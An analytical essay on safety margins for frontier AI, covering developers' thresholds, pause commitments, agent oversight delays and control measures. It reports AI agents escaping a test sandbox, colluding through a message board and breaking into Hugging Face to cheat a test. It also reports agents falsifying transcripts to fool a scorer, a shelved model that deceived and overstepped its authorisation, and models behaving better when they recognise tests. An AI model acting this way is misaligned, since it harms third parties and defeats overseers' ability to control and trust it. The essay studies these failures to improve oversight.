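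OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its December 2023 policy on severe risks, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The company's newer governance framework, which is also its public summary for the EU Code, describes a different margin, in which OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

An advantage of this kind of margin is that safeguards begin sooner when the tests are worse. It also doesn't require a forecast of the growth rate. But "cannot rule out" is a judgement, and a company in a hurry may be too quick to rule out that a model has reached the threshold. Even if OpenAI can safely rule this out today, the model could cross the threshold a few months later, so the approach still depends on frequent testing.

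Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under its first framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). The February 2025 version dropped those intervals and introduced alert thresholds, test results that suggest a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Of the three approaches, this is the closest to the trigger calculation.

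| Developer | Margin | Testing or reporting | Earlier promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | No fixed size; argument about risk | Risk Report every 3–6 months, with extra analyses for some models | Sixfold buffer in effective compute |
| OpenAI (governance framework) | Threshold counts as crossed if it cannot be ruled out | Tests before deployment, and possibly at other stages | Tests at each doubling of effective compute |
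| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Alert threshold below the critical level | Regular tests, with no fixed interval | Tests at each sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning |

All three companies have dropped numbers that outsiders could have checked. This change resembles the gradual loss of margin that Rasmussen described in other organisations, but the numbers had a weak basis to begin with, and some of the safeguards have become stronger. Removing a buffer that nobody could measure makes it harder for outsiders to notice if the margin shrinks, though it does not necessarily make a model more dangerous.

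### Margins in published assessments

Google DeepMind's 2025 report on its model Gemini 2.5 Pro gives an example of a margin in use. The model had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. The company thought a later revision might reach that level within months, so it planned more frequent tests and brought forward its work on safeguards. Its justification was based on time, as in the calculation, but it did not express the remaining distance to the critical level as a factor.

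In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but said that this was becoming harder to establish and that the assessment was more subjective than it wanted. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, although its rules required one only for models above the threshold. It had promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it left the threshold itself unchanged.

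The Astra case is the clearest. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI justified its decision with internal tests and expert assessments, which together meant that it could not rule out Critical ability. By 1 September, OpenAI was describing Astra as the first model it planned to release that met the Critical threshold (Fortune, 2026). Because the company had acted while it was still uncertain, it had about three weeks to strengthen its protections before it described Astra this way.

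As a precaution, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer. According to OpenAI's later history of the project, it restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. The company estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

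A safety margin protects people only if the developer stops when the margin runs out. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. Anthropic removed that general commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as an effort to keep what had worked and be more open about its decisions.

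Anthropic's main argument is that if one company paused while the rest continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore now presents the protections it considers necessary across the industry as recommendations, which it says it cannot follow alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving what it calls highly capable models, those past the threshold for automated research. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It would then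 delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs. Outside these situations, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Suppose five companies each create an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then 4.9 per cent. If one company pauses and the others continue as before, the chance falls to 3.9 per cent. The pause would remove about a fifth of the risk but would badly hurt that company, and if it let a more careless rival take the lead, it might not reduce the risk at all. But each of the five can reason this way, and if they all do, the total stays at 4.9 per cent. A limit that applies to every company would solve this problem, which is why Anthropic asks for regulation.

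The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now regard all such promises from AI companies as worthless. Their complaint has force even if Anthropic is right about competition. A company that promises to stop at a limit gives others a reason to trust it near that limit, and it loses that trust if it changes the promise as the limit approaches. The new policy partly makes up for this with disclosure. It also requires approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when a decision to continue depends heavily on the argument that competitors create similar risks anyway.

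Anthropic has continued to delay some work voluntarily. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* describes two measures from November 2026. The company postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on safeguards. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models. Both measures use time as a safety margin. Two weeks may be enough to catch a fault that shows up in ordinary testing, but would not catch one that takes a month to find.

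### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released the first Astra model, GPT-6 Astra, with extra protections. The company's safety overview lists stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's actions and reasoning, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. The test checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

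Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deception than its predecessor and in some tests misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work.

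OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, even though it had already met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, because it judged the safeguards sufficient. It did not release the next version because that model was less trustworthy, which a capability threshold would not have caught. For a model with dangerous abilities, the safety margin depends on how reliably the model behaves as well as on what it can do. The EU Code lets developers include a model's tendencies in their risk tiers alongside its capabilities.

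The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to give up a planned October launch for safety reasons. The size of the margin it was protecting is less clear. "Didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrow miss, but outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short without knowing the bar and the model's score. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now uses safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and accepts that its stricter requirements slow releases.

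OpenAI also set the standard itself and judged whether the result met it. An internal advisory group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision. Neither arrangement is as independent as the US Navy's separate technical authority for submarine safety.

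OpenAI has since proposed common limits for the industry. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The company suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A shared scale would let companies state their margins in the same unit. But perplexity measures general ability, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

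### Should thresholds measure capability or risk?

Dutch law limits the probability of a flood, regardless of the dike's height. A regulator could similarly limit the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe instead of limiting a model's abilities.

The argument for doing so is that the same ability can be more or less dangerous depending on who can use it and how good the safeguards are. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model to build a weapon, the safeguards fail to stop 1 in 1,000 attempts, and 1 in 1,000 of those that get through end in disaster. The risk of disaster is then about 1 in 1,000 a year. If the safeguards fail to stop 1 in 100 attempts instead, the risk rises to about 1 in 100, although the model's capability has not changed. Regulators could also divide a limit on total risk among companies, and could make that limit stricter to allow for unknown risks, as has been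 suggested for NASA.

Nobody knows these numbers. If each of the three could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure lies somewhere between one disaster a year and one every million years. No company could honestly claim to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 with such an estimate, and a company under commercial pressure could choose inputs that gave the answer it wanted. A capability test at least produces a result before anyone is harmed.

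Supporters of risk limits can reply that every capability threshold relies on an unstated estimate of risk. A developer that requires stronger safeguards for a model that could help a science graduate make a weapon has already assumed something about how many graduates would try. Capabilities can also be hard to measure. Anthropic revised its definition of the automated research threshold in April and July 2026, and said that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

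The EU Code's tiers must describe capabilities, but developers must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, in words if they have no numbers. OpenAI's framework counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but this definition sets no maximum probability.

For now, capability is a better trigger than estimated risk, because a company can test capability before deciding whether to continue. Risk estimates are more useful for choosing the thresholds and comparing safeguards. In the invented example, the absolute risk is uncertain by a factor of a million, but making the safeguards ten times as effective would still reduce the risk about as much as deterring nine out of ten attackers.

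## Can the same reasoning set margins for AI agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A person can decide not to follow a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may have acted hundreds of times before anyone looks. Its safety margin therefore depends on how much it can do before somebody stops it, as well as on the capabilities that developers compare with their thresholds.

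Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, define loss of control inside an AI company as the point when people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes soon enough to prevent serious harm.

The same three inputs apply to AI agents. The dynamics are how fast the agent acts, how long the people and programs overseeing it take to respond, and whether anyone can undo its actions. The outside events include outages, unfamiliar tasks, and hostile inputs, such as instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. The harm from losing control depends on what the agent has permission to do and how many systems it can reach.

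Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) rank losses of control by severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard they are to interrupt). The mildest class, which they call deviation, covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. The worst is human extinction. Because nobody understands well how a model's abilities and tendencies lead to such events, they advise operators to work on what they can control, and to give an agent only the permissions its task requires.

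### Nine hundred actions

Suppose an agent takes 20 consequential actions a minute, meaning actions that change something outside its own workspace. It starts to go wrong. A monitor takes 30 minutes to raise an alert, staff take 10 minutes to decide what to do, and stopping the agent takes another 5. The number of actions before control returns is

rate × response delay = 20 × 45 = 900

Most of the 900 actions may be harmless or easy to reverse. Suppose one in 20 is irreversible, and each of those can destroy up to 1,000 customer records. In the worst case, the company loses 45,000 records. The table shows how different protections change that result.

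| Change to the example | Actions before control returns | Irreversible actions | Records lost, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 45 | 45,000 |
| Total delay of 10 minutes | 200 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Rate limit of 2 actions a minute | 90 | 4.5 | 4,500 |
| Human approval that blocks 95% of harmful irreversible actions | About 860 | 2.3 | 2,250 |
| Permission to reach only 50 records per action | 900 | 45 | 2,250 |
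| Rate limit, approval and narrower permission together | About 86 | 0.2 | 11 |

The rate limit also makes the agent ten times slower at useful work. It has to apply to all copies of the agent together, because ten copies limited to 2 actions a minute each do as much as one copy taking 20.

Approval takes staff time. The agent in the example would ask for approval once a minute, all day. If each request takes two minutes to check properly, the company needs two people on duty for a single agent. A tired reviewer who blocks only half of the harmful requests would let through about 22 irreversible actions instead of two.

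In this example, narrower permissions reduce the loss as much as good approval does, and they work even if nobody notices a problem. Making actions reversible can reduce the loss further. If the company's storage system keeps deleted records for 24 hours, a 45-minute delay causes no loss of records, provided the agent doesn't have permission to erase them permanently.

The calculation also works backwards, like the one for a safe following distance. The fastest acceptable rate is

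tolerable irreversible actions / (irreversible share × response delay)

If a company will tolerate one irreversible action and the delay is 45 minutes, it can allow its agent 0.44 actions a minute. If it cuts the delay to five minutes, it can allow four a minute.

These figures assume that the agent works at a constant rate. An agent that finds passwords or starts more copies of itself can speed up, just as an unstable aircraft deviates faster the further it is from its intended path. If the agent's total rate starts at 20 actions a minute and doubles every 15 minutes, it takes about 3,000 actions in 45 minutes instead of 900. Cutting the delay from 45 minutes to 15 prevents 86 per cent of those actions, compared with 67 per cent when the rate is constant.

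### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test.

OpenAI had relied mainly on isolation. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing software packages through an internal service. The company had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents were also supposed to have no contact with one another.

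The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, with times in UTC.

| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flags odd network activity. Staff trace it to the test and advise that it need not stop. |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over the package service, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume after repairs. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
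| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert starts OpenAI's investigation. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the test runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion. |

The response delay was about eleven and a half days for detection plus five and a half hours to start stopping the runs. The break-in at Hugging Face had ended almost six days before the alert, after Hugging Face's own staff and software found and contained it.

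The agents averaged about five actions a minute, a quarter of the rate in the invented example. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 recorded events in the attackers' log, and The Decoder puts the total at roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days. At that rate, a 45-minute delay would have allowed about 220 actions.

The agents gained administrator-level access to one group of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. The incident would probably count as a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, but agents with the same access and a different goal could have done far more harm.

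OpenAI had other warnings besides the alert on 27 June. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a shared message board and reaching the internet. Even after the July repairs, the people in charge of incident response did not understand how important the message board was. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals. NASA's managers had likewise let flights continue after foam strikes that they thought they understood.

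An ordinary fault in the test was the main thing that pushed the agents towards the limit. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so any given unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and that during training, models probed their surroundings most when a tool or internet connection they expected was missing.

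Blocked tools and impossible requests are routine in office work, so an agent's design basis should include both. A designer who thinks of outside events only as attacks would miss these disturbances.

### How OpenAI shortened the delay

In August 2026, OpenAI set a goal of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, on-call staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas Columbia's managers had asked engineers to prove that the foam was dangerous.

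At 20 actions a minute, an agent could still take about 1,200 actions in that hour. The target also leaves out the time before the monitor detects something, which was by far the longest part of the delay in July.

To check the monitor, OpenAI ran it on a simulation of the July incident. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitor would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. Even if staff had then used their full half hour, they would have had more than 29 hours left. But OpenAI built the monitor after studying this incident, so the test is weaker evidence of how quickly it would catch an unfamiliar one.

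In another incident, in September, a research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Detection had caused 98 per cent of the delay in July, but nearly 90 per cent of the September delay came after a person had seen the alert.

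OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days and later introduced a central stop system called Control Room. The software that runs a model must check with Control Room that a research job may continue before giving the job more output, so the system doesn't depend on the agent or its program obeying an instruction to stop. After a stop order, the job can continue for at most 35 seconds, or about 12 actions if the agent takes 20 a minute. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, adds that every request fails if Control Room breaks down, so an outage cannot leave agents running unsupervised.

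Control Room shortens only the last step in responding to a problem. Someone or something still has to notice it and decide to act, so OpenAI also reduced what agents can access. By November, it was training its frontier models without live internet access and had teams of its strongest models continuously trying to break out of the test environments. OpenAI says the July incident showed that developers should not rely on isolation alone.

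### Oversight has to be faster than the harm

Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods from systems engineering to an imaginary AI company whose agents write code for it. They pieced the company together from public documents by real developers. All three methods look for accidents that arise from the way parts interact, even when no part has failed, as Leveson recommends:

- STPA, which Leveson helped to develop, maps who controls what and asks how each control action could be unsafe, for example by coming too late.
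- STECA examines an early description of a system for missing responsibilities and feedback.
- FRAM traces how normal variations in daily work can add up to a hazard.

One of their main findings is that a delay can make a sound control useless. The order to stop may be correct, and the agent may obey it, but the damage is already done. They question, for example, whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for the speed at which agents act. The requirement can be written as

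time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until serious harm

Oversight has to be fast enough to stop an agent before it causes harm. An hour was short enough for the July incident, because the agents needed more than a day to get from the internet into Hugging Face. An hour would be far too long for an agent that can make irreversible payments, since its first wrong payment may already do the harm. A monitor that reacts after the payment can't prevent this, so somebody has to approve payments beforehand or limit their size.

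Carlucci and colleagues also found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the published arrangements. Developers describe their monitoring and access controls in some detail, but the documents name only who can extend an AI system's use, not who has the authority to pause or restrict it. A developer may have given someone that authority without saying so, but when the authority to stop is unclear, confusion can follow, as it did at OpenAI in September. OpenAI's plan after the July incident includes settling who may pause work and who must approve resuming it.

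Under the analysis, safeguards must also match the agent's actual abilities at all times. If a company checks its safeguards once and then installs a more capable model, it has changed the system without recalculating the margin, much as the Herald of Free Enterprise's operators did when they moved the ferry to another port.

The study tests the methods on an imaginary company, which may differ from any real one. The researchers point out that other analysts could draw the system differently and find other hazards. The methods can show that a response delay matters, but they don't produce a number, so a company still needs its own measurements to know whether 30 minutes is short enough.

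### No agreed scale and no base rates

Engineers can measure in tonnes how much more load a beam can bear before it fails, but there is no similar measure of how close an AI agent is to loss of control. Researchers don't agree on what the term means. Some reserve it for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others include temporary deviations. When Stix and colleagues plotted 12 scenarios from the literature, they had to use arbitrary scales from 0 to 100, with economic damage as a proxy for severity.

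A company can still measure parts of the distance, such as how many minutes it takes to stop an agent, how many irreversible actions the agent could take before then, and how many records it can reach. These measures can't be added together, because a leaked password and a deleted file do different kinds of harm. An agent therefore needs several margins, just as an airliner has separate margins against stalling and running off the runway.

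Missing base rates are a more serious problem. The reliability index and the Dutch flood standards both need an estimate of how often dangerous events occur. Carlucci and colleagues rejected numerical risk models because no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, and because there is no established way to break one down into steps and assign each step a probability.

Lesser incidents are now common enough to count. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". One total counts organisations and the other counts incidents, and neither is a rate because we don't know how many tasks the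 agents completed without trouble.

Even a good record would leave much uncertainty about an agent's rate of serious incidents. If an agent completes 10,000 tasks without a serious incident, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. A company that runs a million tasks a year could then expect up to 300 serious incidents a year. These estimates assume that the tasks are independent and that future tasks will be similar.

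But a company can use surprise drills to measure how quickly it can stop an agent, even if it doesn't know how often agents go wrong. If staff stop the agent within 45 minutes in all of 59 drills, the company can be 95 per cent confident that they would do so at least 95 per cent of the time in similar conditions. It can then set permissions and rate limits so that even the worst an agent could do in that time is tolerable. Like a safety factor, a fixed limit can be set without estimating the probability of failure.

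### Margins against an opponent

In July, the agents looked for weak points in the defences, as attackers do and floods do not. They reached the public internet less than two days after OpenAI brought the repaired package service back online. Some of them came from a model that had been in training while the earlier gaps were open, which gave it chances to learn that such routes existed.

A barrier that is adequate against a random fault can fail when many agents search for a way through it. If one attempt in 1,000 gets through, a single random fault is unlikely to cause trouble, but if 700 agents each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 50 per cent.

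A second, equally strong barrier reduces the chance per attempt to one in a million only if the agents have to pass both barriers in the same attempt. If they can keep their first success and then work on the second barrier, they need about 2,000 attempts on average instead of a million. The agents in July shared passwords and techniques on their message board, so a success by one of them gave the others a head start.

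An alarm that ends the whole attack restores much of the protection. If each failed attempt also has a 1 per cent chance of setting off the alarm, the agents have a 9 per cent chance of passing one barrier before somebody stops them, and a 0.8 per cent chance of passing two. Responders must also cancel any access the agents have gained, or the next group will start where the last one stopped.

Agents may also try to defeat the alarm. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the evaluated transcripts. The agents' written reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the test's automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both points are reassuring about July, but a model that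 wanted to deceive its human overseers could use the same techniques.

This objection rules out margins that depend on the agent not noticing them. It has less force against limits outside the agent's reach. An agent without a password for the payment system cannot spend money by arguing well, but it may find a password elsewhere. Designers therefore have to assume that the agent will search for one, and the tests should include such a search. OpenAI uses its own models to attack its test environments, which is a sensible step and, according to The Straits Times, has already exposed unknown flaws. Even if those models found no flaws, a more capable model might.

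### Copies that fail together

A model is a common cause of failure because a thousand copies of it may misread an instruction in the same way at the same time, whereas one employee's misreading is a local problem.

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack. While the attack was spreading, 533 agents were active, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. If each agent had independently had a 1 in 100 chance of joining, about five would have joined. The agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, but joined to help the others cheat. They had similar training, similar tasks and the same messages in front of them, so their decisions don't count as hundreds of separate pieces of evidence about how models behave.

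Oversight has the same weakness if the monitor is a copy of the agent, or if two monitors are copies of each other. In the second case, the extra monitor adds little because the same fault can make both fail.

Engineers combine different kinds of safeguards so that a single cause is less likely to defeat them all, and AI developers can do the same. OpenAI's monitoring combines detectors that read a model's internal activity, automated reviewers that read its conversations and actions, and agents that investigate further. These layers use different evidence, which should help, but some of them are AI models and may share faults. Independent teams of programmers made similar mistakes in the experiments on software reliability, so a company shouldn't multiply its monitors' miss rates to estimate how often they all fail without testing them on the same cases. Fixed limits on permissions and total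 action rates are useful partly because they work in a completely different way from the monitors.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A beam behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a bridge, but an AI model may behave differently in tests than in use. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained a model called o3 to follow rules against hiding or distorting information. The share of tests in which o3 hid or distorted information fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that models may have behaved better because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

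The possible error is large. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 per cent of them, then a measured failure rate of 0.4 per cent means a true failure rate of 4 per cent. If it recognises every test, the tests don't measure how it behaves elsewhere.

Tests can also mislead without any deception by the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that went through the usual evaluations but failed in new ways once staff began to use it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and then restored limited access. Test results also depend on the model's setup, so a change of instructions can make them obsolete. In early experiments after the Hugging Face incident, giving models the instructions and software that customers' versions use cut their tendency to attack the test's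 infrastructure more than 100-fold.

Engineers have a partial remedy for the gap between tests and service. The X-59 team planned to measure margins in flight and to continue only while the margins stayed above a set minimum. A company can similarly give an agent few permissions at first and add more as its record grows. The record has to come from real work under monitoring, and it can still be misleading if a model behaves well only until it has enough access to do serious harm. The permissions should therefore never allow more harm than the company could tolerate if the record turned out to be worthless.

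### System safety or safety cases?

Specialists disagree about where to start. One group wants to start with the whole system in which the AI works. Roel Dobbe, a Dutch researcher who applied Leveson's ideas to AI in 2022, argues that safety depends on people, institutions and technology together, so engineers cannot establish it by examining a model alone. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued in 2023 that making a model follow human intentions is not the same as making a system safe. She proposed that developers first define the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, as makers of driverless cars do, and then assess its hazards under those conditions.

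Khlaaf's proposal is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which people may use for almost anything. It is easier to apply to an agent, because the operator can choose the agent's tasks and permissions. An agent that sorts invoices and can access only the invoice system has fairly clear operating conditions, even if its model could also write a virus.

Others would rather make developers argue for each system's safety in a safety case. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument that a developer of advanced AI can make: that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite its abilities, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. The July incident undermined an argument based on controls, since OpenAI had relied on isolation to control models while testing their ability to break into systems.

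OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job that runs agents. Its research index, *Safety Systems*, describes the company's first guidelines for these cases, which cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation.

The two approaches can work together. A hazard analysis identifies ways to lose control, and a safety case requires the developer to state how well it has dealt with them. The developer could claim that the agent in the example will never take more than two irreversible actions before somebody stops it. The evidence would be the results of drills, the permissions in force, and attempts by other models to get around those permissions. An outsider could check each part of this case more easily than a general claim that the agent is safe.

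A safety case is weaker without a hazard analysis, because its writers are looking for reasons to approve the system. They may leave out the impossible task or the shared message board because nobody asked what could go wrong. The hazard analysis should therefore come first, and people who do not need the approval should review the case.

OpenAI has signed agreements to give four outside evaluators, including Apollo Research and METR, access to its internal models and monitoring systems. An earlier pilot suggests that such reviews are worthwhile. The Straits Times reports that in it, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood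 have not verified the fixes.
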